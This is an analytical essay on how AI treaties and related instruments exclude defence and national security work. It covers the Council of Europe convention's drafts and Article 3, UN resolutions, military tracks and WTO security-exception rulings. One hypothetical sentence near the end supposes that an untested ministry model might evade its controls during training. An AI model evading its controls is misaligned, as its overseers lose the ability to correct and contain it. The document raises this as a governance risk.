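# National security exceptions, reservations and carve-outs in AI agreements

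## What it means for a treaty to leave security work out

A carve-out is any device that lets a state join a treaty but exempt some of its activities from the treaty's duties. States often ask for carve-outs to protect the work of their armed forces and intelligence services, and have long done so. In 1903 France and Britain agreed to send their legal disputes to the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, unless a dispute touched "the vital interests, the independence, or the honour" of either state. Pellet (2000), in *Fifth report on reservations to treaties*, cites that clause as the model for many later treaties. He wrote the report for the International Law Commission, the United Nations body of jurists that codifies international law.

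According to Pellet, a state is free to stay out of a treaty, but once it has joined, general law gives it very few ways to escape, so governments try to limit their duties beforehand. Limiting duties this way brings in more states, and the treaty's core aim (its "object and purpose" in legal terms) is supposed to survive. Pellet finds that governments most want such limits where a treaty deals with sensitive matters or imposes heavy duties, and where the parties' situations differ widely. A treaty on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, would probably meet all of these conditions.

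### Devices that negotiators write into the text

Negotiators can define a treaty's subject so narrowly that a given activity falls outside it. The treaty then creates no duties for that activity, and governments need no exception for it. Definitions have been disputed in the talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. A group of government experts has led these talks since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1981 treaty. According to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a few states, including China, Israel, Russia and the United States, insisted in 2025 on keeping "lethal" in the description of these weapons. Most states wanted the word removed, and some warned of a loophole for weapons that injure people or damage objects. India, Japan and Singapore also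 favoured limiting the description to weapons that not only select and engage a target but also identify it. Most others replied that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra word could narrow the talks too far. Bruun and colleagues attribute these disputes to the states' interest in which weapons a future instrument would exclude.

A scope exclusion places a named activity outside the treaty from the start and for every party, so nobody has to invoke it. The Council of Europe's convention on AI excludes national defence in this way, as the European Commission (2025) notes in its summary.

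A security exception leaves the activity inside the treaty but lets a party depart from a duty on grounds of security. Negotiators write it into the treaty, but it takes effect only when a party invokes it for a particular measure. One example is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the world trade agreement of 1947. Pellet groups such exceptions with scope exclusions as "restrictive clauses", because both limit a duty from within the text. But exceptions make it easier to check on a state, because other parties can question the decision to invoke one, or perhaps take it to a tribunal, whereas a scope exclusion gives them no such act to contest. Some exceptions, which lawyers call self-judging, let the state that invokes them decide, wholly or partly, whether their conditions are met.

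### Devices that a state uses on joining

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1980), the 1969 treaty on how treaties work, defines a reservation as a statement by which a state, on joining a treaty, excludes or changes the legal effect of a provision for itself. A state that has already joined can add a reservation only if the treaty allows it or no other party opposes it, according to the International Law Commission's *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (Centre for International Law, 2011). One ground for finding a reservation invalid is that it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

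The same guidance lists a clause limiting a treaty's scope as an alternative to a reservation that can achieve a comparable result. Pellet shows the difference with two treaties on the peaceful settlement of disputes, both of which provide for excluding disputes about a state's domestic affairs. A clause in the 1957 European convention excludes these disputes for all parties. Under the 1949 General Act of Arbitration, a state that wants to exclude them must make a reservation when it accedes, and the full procedure still applies among the parties that made none.

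An understanding is also a unilateral statement, usually made on joining. The state explains how it reads a provision and claims not to change the provision's legal effect. The United Nations records one that Afghanistan made when it signed the Vienna Convention. Article 62 of that convention bars a state from using changed circumstances to escape a treaty that fixes a boundary, and Afghanistan understood this bar not to cover "unequal and illegal treaties". Such a reading may free a state from substantial obligations, so the Guide to Practice classifies a statement by the legal effect its author intends, whatever the author calls it. If a government joined an AI treaty with an "understanding" that the words "AI model" did not include classified models, and the text plainly did include them, the statement would be a reservation.

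### Devices for later

A derogation is a temporary suspension of named duties during an emergency, which the state has to notify. It operates after joining, for as long as the emergency lasts. Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights permits one in war or another public emergency "threatening the life of the nation", and only as far as the situation strictly requires. The state must keep the Secretary General of the Council of Europe informed of its measures and its reasons. (Pellet's vocabulary differs. He calls this a saving clause, and uses "derogation" for a release that the other parties have to authorise.)

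Withdrawal ends a state's future duties under the treaty, usually after a notice period. Under the Vienna Convention, a state may leave as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state may leave only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and the state must give at least twelve months' notice. Withdrawal covers the whole treaty unless the treaty provides otherwise or the parties agree otherwise. A government that withdrew to exempt a single classified laboratory would therefore give up the rest of the treaty too, including its right to hold the other parties to their duties.

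States can also combine these devices. France joined the European Convention on Human Rights with a reservation to Article 15 that changed the terms of its own right to derogate.

### Four questions to ask of any carve-out

The name of a device is less informative than who may invoke it, for what purpose, on whose judgment, and which duties remain afterwards. The table shows the usual position on each of these points, but a particular treaty can change any of them.

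| Device | Who may invoke it | For what | On whose judgment | Duties that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition | Nobody needs to | Anything outside the defined term | Each party's own reading, unless a court or treaty body can rule | All duties for what falls inside the term |
| Scope exclusion | Nobody needs to | The activity that the clause names | Each party's own reading, unless a court or treaty body can rule | All duties for other activities |
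| Security exception | Any party | A measure that meets the conditions of the clause | A tribunal's, or the party's own if the clause is self-judging | All duties from which the measure does not depart |
| Reservation | The state that made it on joining | The provisions that it names | The state's own, subject to the rules on validity and to objections | The rest of the treaty |
| Understanding | The state that made it | The words that it interprets | The state offers a reading, which others may reject | All of them, on that reading |
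| Derogation | A party in an emergency | The duties that the treaty allows it to suspend | The party's own at first, with whatever review the treaty provides | All others, and the suspended ones when the emergency ends |
| Withdrawal | Any party with a right to leave | Normally the whole treaty | The party's own, within any conditions in the treaty | The whole treaty until the notice runs out |

None of these devices removes a state's duties under other sources of law. The Vienna Convention includes this rule expressly for withdrawal and suspension. A state that leaves or suspends a treaty must still fulfil any duty that international law imposes on it independently of that treaty. An army that an AI treaty did not cover would still have to obey the laws of war.

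The last column covers only the state that uses the device, but its partners' duties may shrink too. Suppose three states agree to send each other reports on their large AI training runs, and the first makes a reservation for its military laboratories. Under the Vienna Convention's rules the reservation is reciprocal, so the second and third states no longer owe the first any reports on their own military laboratories, though they still owe them to each other. If the negotiators had written a scope exclusion for military work instead, no state would owe any other a report on it. Pellet considers it inconceivable that one state's emergency derogation under the human rights convention would release the others from their duties. Of the three devices, the scope exclusion therefore takes the most military work out of the treaty and the derogation the least.

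### Defence, security, intelligence and law enforcement

Participants in this debate tend to conflate four kinds of state work. National defence is the work of the armed forces and of the ministries, laboratories and contractors that equip them. National security is wider. It includes protection against espionage, sabotage and terrorism as well as armed attack, and civilian agencies, police forces and private companies do much of it. Intelligence is the gathering and analysis of information, often in secret, for defence or national security. Some intelligence services belong to a defence ministry and others answer to a civilian minister. Law enforcement is the prevention, investigation and prosecution of crime.

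A treaty that excludes only national defence still covers a civilian intelligence service. If negotiators write "national security" instead, the treaty excludes that service too, and perhaps also the company that writes its software. Drafters also have to decide whether to exclude organisations or activities. If the clause excludes "the armed forces", the treaty does not apply to army engineers who use an AI model to plan flood relief, but it does apply to a private firm that analyses satellite pictures for a general. A clause that excludes defence activities would probably reverse both results.

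The boundary around security work is hardest to hold in policing. A police force might use the same AI model to search seized phones in a burglary case one week and a bomb plot the next. The Council of Europe (2024) states in the commentary on its AI convention that the convention covers regular law enforcement if and insofar as national security interests are not at stake, so the treaty could apply to the tool in one case and not in the other. Gaps can also arise when talks focus on military use. The expert talks on autonomous weapons concentrate on the law of armed conflict, and Bruun and colleagues report that many states welcomed a separate United Nations meeting in May 2025 as a chance to discuss police use of the same weapons.

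### The stages of a model's life

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of tasks and that developers can build into many systems. A carve-out may cover one stage of the model's lifecycle but not another.

Developers first train an AI model by running very large amounts of text and other data through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights. A program changes these numbers step by step until the network performs well. Training compute is the number of calculations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training produces a set of files containing the weights, and anyone who has the files can copy them.

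Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, normally on far less data, to fit it to a task or change its behaviour. Internal use means the developer runs the model for its own purposes, such as writing software or helping with research on the next model, without offering it to anyone outside. Deployment makes the model available to users. The developer may keep the weights and give customers access over a network, or give them a copy to run on their own machines.

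Legal texts divide the sequence in other ways. The Council of Europe commentary names eight activities, from planning to retirement. It includes fine-tuning in development, lists testing, supply and deployment separately, and notes that the activities often repeat and need not come in order. The drafters meant the list only as examples, but it has no separate entry for internal use. This omission matters for security work because a ministry can train a model and rely on it for years without supplying it to anyone.

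The same model can serve a bank and an army because most of what it learns in training is not tied to any customer. A model that can find the risky clauses in a long contract can also find the weak points of a supply line in a captured logistics manual. Skill at finding faults in a bank's software is equally useful for breaking into someone else's. The differences come later, from the fine-tuning data, the instructions, the connected tools and the people allowed to use the model. Lawyers and engineers call such technology dual use, meaning it suits both civilian and military purposes. With older dual-use goods, an inspector could sometimes judge the purpose from the shape of a machine or the purity of a chemical, but an inspector can't tell a bank's copy of a model from an army's by examining the weights if the weights are the same.

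### Two invented projects

Two imaginary cases make these distinctions easier to test.

In Project A, a defence ministry trains a frontier model in a classified data centre. Its own staff fine-tune the model on military data and use it for planning, weapons research and cyber operations. Every stage takes place inside the ministry, and no outsider sees the weights or learns how much compute the ministry used for training.

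In Project B, a company trains a commercial model in an ordinary data centre and sells access to banks, hospitals and software firms. It also supplies a copy to an intelligence agency, which installs it on a closed network and fine-tunes it on secret files. The company does not know what the agency does with the copy. The agency's copy has the same weights as the commercial model on the day of delivery, but the two may diverge after that.

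Suppose a treaty requires its parties to ensure that every model above a certain training compute is tested for dangerous abilities, but excludes national defence from its scope. Project A falls outside the treaty from the start. Project B is harder to classify. The company trained the original model for the civilian market, so the duty to test seems to apply to it. Whether the duty also applies to the agency's copy depends on whether intelligence counts as defence and whether fine-tuning legally produces a new model.

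The central question is whether a treaty on frontier AI could exclude defence work and still reduce the risk that led governments to make it. A dangerous ability can arise during training in a defence ministry's data centre as easily as in a company's, and an exclusion would leave the ministry's work without any outside check. But if the treaty covered ministries, the states whose programmes matter most might stay out.

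## How existing AI instruments exclude military and intelligence uses

Governments have so far negotiated one binding treaty on AI in general, and it excludes most military and intelligence work. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, drafted it with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Israel and Japan. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 (Council of Europe, 2024). It requires each party to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, for instance through measures on transparency, oversight and accountability.

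Under Article 3, the convention applies in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private actors, each party chooses between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures". The duties are therefore strictest for the state's own work, but three paragraphs of the same article exclude much of that work.

| Paragraph of Article 3 | Who may rely on it | For what | On whose judgment | Duties that remain |
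|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (national security) | Any party, without notice | Activities "related to the protection of its national security interests" | The party's own; the article names no reviewer | Other international law, including human rights law, and respect for democratic institutions |
| 3 (research) | Nobody needs to | Research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law | The party's own; the article names no reviewer | The convention's articles on safe innovation and on sharing information about risks |
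| 4 (defence) | Nobody needs to | "Matters relating to national defence" | The party's own; the article names no reviewer | Only law outside the convention |

### What the three paragraphs exclude

Under paragraph 2, a party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to its national security activities, though it may choose to do so. According to the Council of Europe commentary, this exemption applies regardless of the type of organisation involved, so it covers a software company working for an intelligence service as well as the service itself.

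Paragraph 2 rests on an "understanding" that the excluded activities comply with international law and respect the party's democratic institutions. The commentary explains that when security work interferes with human rights, the interference must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact and, under the treaties that require it, be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. Those duties come from other treaties that bind the party anyway, so the exclusion frees it only from the convention's own measures on AI.

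The commentary also limits the exclusion, which covers activities "only if and insofar" as they relate to national security. The test is intended use rather than capability, so work on dual-use systems stays in scope insofar as somebody intends to use them for other purposes. In Project B, the invented case of a company that supplies both banks and an intelligence agency, the convention would apply to the commercial model, to the extent that the party applies it to private firms, but not to the copy on the agency's closed network.

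The test works less well for the training run that produced both. "Insofar as" suggests dividing the activity by purpose, but nobody can divide a training run into civilian and secret parts. The more natural reading keeps the whole run in scope because it has a civilian purpose. A party could argue otherwise, and the commentary is expressly not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

Paragraph 3 does not mention security, but for frontier AI it could matter as much as the other two. It excludes research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", except for the risky testing described in the table. The drafters intended that if a system later becomes available, its design and development should in principle comply with the convention too. But Article 3 does not define "made available for use", so it is unclear whether internal use counts.

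Paragraph 4 is a single unconditional sentence that lacks even paragraph 2's understanding about international law. The drafters took its wording from Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's Statute, the organisation's founding treaty, which excludes national defence from the organisation's work. According to the commentary, international law still covers military AI. Project A, in which a defence ministry trains its own frontier model in a classified data centre, falls under this paragraph at every stage.

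### How the wording changed between drafts

The defence exclusion came before a separate one for national security. The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft* (2023), which the chair of the negotiating committee prepared in January of that year, excluded AI systems "used for purposes related to national defense" from its scope. It had no separate exclusion for national security. A government could restrict the draft's rights to redress and human review only by law and only where necessary and proportionate in a democratic society.

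The chair's next text, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2023), had neither exclusion in its scope article. It treated security as a possible reason for limiting particular principles. A state could make exceptions for national security or defence if its domestic law and international obligations already permitted them. The committee had not yet discussed this idea when the draft came out, and it was dropped in the next round of talks.

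In December 2023, after the second reading, the Council of Europe (2023) published a draft with four alternative clauses on national security and a separate proposal to exclude defence.

- Option A freed a party from applying the convention to AI that protected "essential" national security interests, including through foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence. It did so only "if" the activities complied with international law and respected democratic institutions.
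- Option A2 was similar, but left out the condition about democratic institutions.
- Option B protected a party's ability to take the measures "that it determines are necessary" for its national security, consistent with its obligations under international law. This was a self-judging clause.
- Option C let a party restrict particular provisions if the activities were "necessary" to protect essential security interests and complied with international law.

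The adopted paragraph 2 is based on Option A but is looser. It drops the word "essential" and requires only that an activity be "related to" security interests. The negotiators also replaced "if" with "with the understanding that". Option A made compliance with international law a condition, so a surveillance programme that violated human rights would arguably have fallen under the convention. Under the adopted wording, a party can argue that compliance is only an assumption and that a violation leaves the exclusion in place. Supporters of a narrow clause kept out Option B's self-judging words, but this may have gained them little in practice, since the adopted text appoints no one to review a party's judgment.

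### The objections and the reply

Civil society groups opposed both exclusions. In July, the Swiss digital rights group Digitale Gesellschaft (2023) published a statement asking the negotiators not to exempt national defence or national security.

In *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI*, the Conference of INGOs (CINGO), which represents international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, saw no reason for an AI treaty to allow broader national security exceptions than the European Convention on Human Rights, which covers the same rights. The European Convention lets states restrict rights for national security if the restriction has a basis in law and is necessary and proportionate. The European Court of Human Rights gives governments some latitude in that assessment but no blanket exceptions. CINGO proposed that the negotiators either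 leave national security out of the text and let national courts weigh it, or mention it only as a ground for restriction under the usual conditions. ECNL, a civil society organisation that represented CINGO in the talks, lists seven other groups that endorsed this position, including Access Now and AlgorithmWatch.

The drafters replied in the commentary that many human rights treaties already cover national security, so the excluded activities remain subject to those treaties. CINGO had anticipated this reply and objected that the European human rights convention does not bind the United States, Canada, Mexico, Japan, Israel or the other non-European states that may join the AI convention later. CINGO is right about that treaty, but its objection is weaker for the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty that puts similar conditions on security restrictions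 and to which all five of those states belong. Still, no international court enforces the Covenant, so a person in one of those states has a weaker remedy than a person in France.

The Parliamentary Assembly, the Council of Europe's body of national parliamentarians, received the text in March 2024, after the negotiators had finished. Its legal affairs committee proposed changes in a report by the Icelandic member Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir (*Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The committee wanted to delete the defence exclusion and rewrite paragraph 2 so that a party could restrict the convention's provisions only where its AI activities were lawful and "necessary" to protect national security or defence interests. This was close to Option C. It would have brought armed forces under the convention and given their governments a security exception, with a necessity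 test that other parties could have held them to. The adopted text contains neither change.

Ævarsdóttir also criticised the procedure because a drafting group open only to potential parties settled the compromises on scope at the very end, leaving the full committee no time to analyse or debate them properly. According to CAIDP's *The CoE Convention on AI*, civil society observers had complained in July 2023 about being excluded from that group. The successive drafts therefore show the states' changes much more clearly than their reasons.

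### Nobody rules on what counts as national security

*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, a 2024 post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, criticised Article 3(2) as a "blanket exemption". The commentary's phrase "only if and insofar" counts against that description, but Article 3 does not assign any court, committee or official to apply the phrase to real programmes. A party need not even tell the others that it is relying on the paragraph. The rules for private firms are stricter, because each party must file a declaration on how it will deal with them, which the Secretary General passes on to the other parties.

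The convention provides for a Conference of the Parties. Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site, describes it as a forum that would interpret the treaty and monitor how parties carry it out, without the powers of a court or a sanctions authority. The Conference could discuss a doubtful use of paragraph 2 if it learned of one. National courts could also hear complaints about security programmes, but under domestic law or human rights treaties, and usually only after somebody had discovered the programme.

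None of this has been tested, because the convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. Portfolio reports that by September 2026 only the European Union had deposited one, although the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan had also signed. The EU relies mainly on its own AI Act to carry out the convention, and that law also excludes military, defence and national security uses. Signatories must already refrain from defeating the treaty's object and purpose, but this duty can hardly extend to activities the treaty excludes.

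### The non-military limit at the United Nations

United Nations General Assembly Resolution 78/265 of March 2024, the Assembly's first on AI in general, promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems and defines these as systems in the non-military domain. Resolution 78/311 of July 2024, on helping countries that lack AI capacity, has the same limit.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, which created two bodies with mandates limited to the non-military domain. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 expert members, who assess research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and other participants together to discuss policy.

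Resolutions like these are recommendations, so the limit restricts what the two bodies may study and discuss but does not free any state from a legal duty. The limit is also narrower than a national security exclusion, so the panel could in principle consider a civilian intelligence service's use of AI, although the service would have little reason to supply information.

General-purpose models also weaken the limit. If the panel found that a commercial model could help plan a cyberattack, the finding would hold for an army's copy of the model too. But the panel would not learn how the army had fine-tuned its copy, or anything about a model that a ministry had trained in secret.

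### The separate military track

States discuss military AI in other forums, including the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in The Hague in 2023. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 states present endorsed the final declaration. The United States and China did not. The declaration is a political commitment and is not legally binding.

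A separate line of UN General Assembly resolutions deals with AI in the military domain and has led to informal exchanges in Geneva, where governments compare views but have no mandate to negotiate rules. The expert group on autonomous weapons has a stronger mandate, which is to formulate elements of a possible instrument. But it decides by consensus, and states have left open whether the instrument would be binding. Bruun and colleagues describe states still arguing in 2025 over which weapons it should cover. The group's mandate ran to a review conference in November 2026. Even if the group fully succeeded, the instrument would not cover an AI model that plans a campaign or writes malicious software for an army.

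The United States and China, the two states with the largest frontier AI industries, have also dealt with each other directly. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the meeting on CNBC the next day. His statements, quoted in the Straits Times article *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, are not quite consistent. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He later said that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. The version about major operations is far narrower, because a drone strike on a single vehicle follows from a military decision but few commanders would call it a major operation.

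China's account is more general. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua that the Global Times (2026) used in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*. His remarks on AI in that report do not refer to military decisions. The Chinese summary of the talks also promised greater cooperation on AI, as The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. These statements are compatible with Bessent's account but do not confirm it. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

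In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House put this in a written statement and the official Chinese summary echoed it, as Asia Financial reported in *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The 2026 understanding covers much more military activity but is less well documented, because the evidence for its military content is an interview with one minister.

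The two governments have channels they could use to make it more precise. Trump and Xi agreed on an AI safety channel in September, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Bessent has also met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, to create a dialogue in which each side can notify the other of AI threats, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

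### The White House accord

The US government has turned to voluntary commitments from companies. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six firms (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred name for AI. The Associated Press (2026) described the accord as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and no court can enforce it.

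These measures concern how a company governs itself. They do not cover Project A, because a defence ministry that trains its own model is not a signatory and has no board of directors. In Project B, an outside auditor might examine the company's controls before the intelligence agency received its copy, but could not see the copy after that.

### Why exclusion became routine

These exclusions partly reflect the mandates of the organisations in which the instruments are negotiated. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* emphasises that the treaty has to be understood in the context of the body that negotiated it, which affected its scope. The Council of Europe's Statute already contained a sentence excluding defence that the drafters could use. The UN General Assembly has long handled disarmament in a separate committee, so a resolution on AI for development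 can leave military questions to that committee.

The organisation's mandate does not fully explain these exclusions. The Assembly's legal affairs committee knew the Statute and still proposed deleting the defence exclusion, so at least some of the organisation's own parliamentarians did not think the Statute required it. The Statute did not require an exclusion for national security either. The chair's January 2023 draft excluded only defence, and clauses exempting all of a party's national security work appeared after states had negotiated over the text. This sequence suggests that the defence exclusion came from institutional habit and the national security exclusion from bargaining between states.

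The exclusion probably also saved time. The committee held ten meetings between April 2022 and March 2024, a short period for a treaty among dozens of states with different legal traditions. Even so, scope was among the last questions the drafting group settled. Negotiating the duties of armed forces would surely have taken longer, and some governments would have had to send different officials.

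The usual argument for exclusion is that it brings in more states. The convention's record only partly supports this. The United States and the United Kingdom signed early, and might not have if the treaty had covered their intelligence services, but two years later no state had ratified it. According to Portfolio, the slow pace may be due partly to domestic procedure and partly to governments' caution about a Conference of the Parties that could gradually narrow their freedom in a field important to national security. If so, the exclusions did not remove the worry they were meant to address.

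### Whether the military track fills the gap

A separate track is defensible in principle because military AI raises questions about targeting and command that a human rights body is badly placed to answer, and specialists might agree on better rules in their own forum. The AI convention's preamble refers to possible further instruments on specific issues, although the Council of Europe's Statute would be an obstacle to one on defence. For frontier AI, a military track would have to bind the states with the largest programmes and cover what the civilian instruments leave out, including training, testing and internal use, but at present it does neither.

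Suppose the ministry in Project A trained a model with dangerous abilities and never tested it. The ministry could still honour Bessent's version of the Trump-Xi understanding by having an officer approve each major operation. That approval would not protect against the model evading its controls during training or a spy copying the weights. The laws of war and human rights law would still apply to the ministry, but they mainly govern how it treats people, and they do not require a model above a certain training compute to pass a safety test.

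AI-specific rules cover civilian intelligence services even less than they cover militaries. The Council of Europe convention lets each party exclude these services' national security work. The autonomous weapons talks and the REAIM summits concern military uses, and Bessent spoke only of military decisions. An intelligence agency could fine-tune a frontier model to break into foreign computer networks without coming under a binding AI duty in any of these instruments.

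## Security exceptions that a state judges for itself in trade and investment treaties

The negotiators of the Council of Europe's AI convention rejected a clause that would have let each party determine which security measures were necessary. Trade treaties have used similar wording since 1947, and tribunals have had to decide how much discretion it gives the state that invokes it. Most of the argument concerns Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which is now part of World Trade Organization (WTO) law and can be invoked by any WTO member.

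### Which words belong to the invoking state

Paragraph (a) of the article lets a member withhold "any information the disclosure of which it considers contrary to its essential security interests". Paragraph (b) lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must, however, relate to nuclear materials, relate to trade in arms or in other goods meant directly or indirectly to supply a military establishment, or be "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations". Paragraph (c) lets a member act on its obligations under the UN Charter to maintain peace.

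Lawyers disagree about how much of paragraph (b) the words "it considers" cover. They could apply only to "necessary", or also to the choice of security interests. On the widest reading they apply to the list as well, so a government decides for itself whether an emergency exists. A WTO panel, a three-member tribunal of first instance, first ruled on the question in *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). Ukraine had complained about Russian restrictions on its goods, and the United States made submissions as a third party.

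| Words in paragraph (b) | Russia and the United States | Ukraine | The panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "necessary" | The state decides | The state decides, if it could reasonably reach that conclusion | The state decides |
| "its essential security interests" | The state decides | The panel interprets the term, and the state sets its level of protection | The state decides, in good faith, and must say what the interest is |
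| The three listed circumstances | The state decides | The panel decides | The panel decides |

Other governments took positions in between. Australia would have let the state define its interests and judge necessity, while a panel checked for a sufficient link between the two. Singapore considered even the existence of an emergency "inherently subjective" but would still have required good faith.

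The panel rejected the widest reading mainly because the list is meant to limit the state's discretion. If the state also judged whether its action fell within the list, the list would limit nothing. The United States has never accepted this. The Office of the US Trade Representative's *United States – Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminum Products*, a summary from a later case over US steel tariffs, argued that because "taken in time of" describes the action and not the security interest, the emergency forms part of a single right to take the action that the state considers necessary.

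### How the panel reviewed Russia's restrictions

Russia had banned the road and rail transit of some Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, and required the rest to take a detour through Belarus under seal. It argued that the panel could only record that Russia had invoked Article XXI, and it did not try to show that the measures complied with trade law.

The panel then considered whether there was an emergency in international relations. It defined one as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Ordinary political and economic disputes do not count unless they give rise to military, defence or public-order interests. The panel relied on a UN General Assembly resolution of December 2016, which recognised that the situation between the two countries involved armed conflict, and on the sanctions that other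 states had imposed on Russia. It expressly declined to consider who was responsible, so on this approach a government can rely on an emergency that it caused itself.

The panel then understood essential security interests to mean protecting a state's territory and people from outside threats and maintaining law and order at home. Each member may generally define its own, but it must do so in good faith and can't simply relabel a trade interest as a security interest. It must also describe the interest in enough detail to show that it is genuine, and it must give more detail the further the emergency is from armed conflict.

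Russia told the panel very little about the situation. It asked a "hypothetical question" about unrest in a neighbouring country, a border out of control, refugees and sanctions. When the panel asked how closely this matched the facts, Russia's representative replied that a hypothetical avoided introducing information that Russia could not disclose. He also pointed to a report that Ukraine itself had filed at the WTO, which mentioned the annexation of Crimea and the military conflict in the east. The panel found Russia's description "minimally satisfactory" because the interests at stake in an armed conflict on the border were obvious.

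Last, the panel asked whether the restrictions were so remote from the emergency that Russia could not plausibly have adopted them to protect those interests. Ukraine argued that Russia was retaliating for Ukraine's trade agreement with the European Union. The panel agreed that some of the restrictions were a direct response to that agreement, but called this only a partial explanation, since Ukraine's turn towards the EU was closely connected with the events that led to the emergency. The panel found that the measures met the plausibility test because they restricted traffic across an insecure border.

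The panel let Russia decide whether its restrictions were necessary, so it did not consider whether Russia could have secured the border with less harm to trade. Russia won and kept the restrictions, and the WTO's members adopted the report in April 2019. Ukraine did establish that panels may review a state's use of the exception. But the standard is low, and a state with a commercial or political motive can still rely on the exception if a security motive is also plausible.

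### What later panels did with the test

A dispute over sports broadcasts was the first in which a state invoking a security exception partly lost. Saudi Arabia and several other states in the region broke off relations with Qatar on 5 June 2017. A Qatari broadcaster, beIN, then found that a pirate service called beoutQ was using its programmes. According to WITA, a trade association in Washington, beIN could not hire Saudi lawyers, and the Saudi authorities brought no criminal case. Qatar complained under the WTO's agreement on intellectual property, whose security exception is worded almost the same as the GATT's.

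The WTO panel report *Saudi Arabia – Measures Concerning the Protection of Intellectual Property Rights* (2020) applied the test from the Russian case. The panel treated the break in relations with Qatar as an emergency and accepted Saudi Arabia's stated interest in protecting itself from terrorism and extremism. Alghadeer TV, an Iraqi broadcaster, reported that the panel let Saudi Arabia keep beIN from obtaining lawyers but found its failure to act against beoutQ unlawful. Keeping beIN from obtaining lawyers was consistent with a general policy of ending contact with Qataris. Prosecuting the pirates required no contact with Qataris because, as IRIS Legal Observations' *WTO: Panel Report on sports piracy in Saudi Arabia* notes, the evidence indicated that people or firms under Saudi jurisdiction ran the service. A panel reviewing plausibility can therefore accept one measure and reject another,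 even when a government defends them together.

The United States lost on the earlier question of whether there was an emergency. In 2018 it had imposed duties of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, arguing that imports weakened industries its security depended on. China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye each complained. In December 2022 the panel in China's case (WTO (2022)) did not find that the United States had acted in time of war or another emergency in international relations. The other three panels reached the same result, according to Third World Network, an international research and advocacy organisation. All four recommended that the United States bring its measures into line with WTO law, and none needed to consider plausibility.

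A fifth report that month concerned a US rule that goods from Hong Kong must be marked "China". The United States cited China's suppression of political freedoms in the city. The panel accepted that relations had deteriorated but did not think the situation grave enough to be an emergency.

In the steel cases, the United States mainly argued that no panel could examine the matter. USTR's *United States – Certain Measures on Steel and Aluminum Products* (2019), the submission in the dispute with China, argued that the panel could find only that the United States had invoked Article XXI. *The Curious Case of US Self-Judging, Part 2* (2023), a post on a trade law blog, describes how the United States then argued in its closing statements that it had acted in an emergency after all. The complainants objected to the timing. A government that refuses on principle to justify a measure risks having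 a panel review it anyway, with little evidence in its favour.

### The position in 2026

The United States appealed against the reports in January 2023, but the WTO's Appellate Body has lacked enough members to hear new cases since December 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments. WTO members cannot adopt a report while an appeal against it is pending, so the rulings on steel, aluminium and origin marking are not binding. Saudi Arabia had similarly appealed a panel report on intellectual property measures on 28 July 2020, when no division of the Appellate Body was available (antidumping.vn, *Saudi Arabia appeals panel report regarding intellectual property measures*, 2020). The parties later ended that case by agreement. The United States kept its metal tariffs and in 2025 raised them to 50% for most countries.

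The members adopted the report in only one of these cases, which Russia won. Every government that lost one of them on a security exception was able to stop the ruling from taking effect.

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of the advanced chips used for frontier AI and the equipment to make them, citing the chips' use in military systems and supercomputers. That December China requested WTO consultations, the first step in a dispute. The United States replied that national security was not a matter for WTO dispute settlement, and the complaint appears never to have reached a panel.

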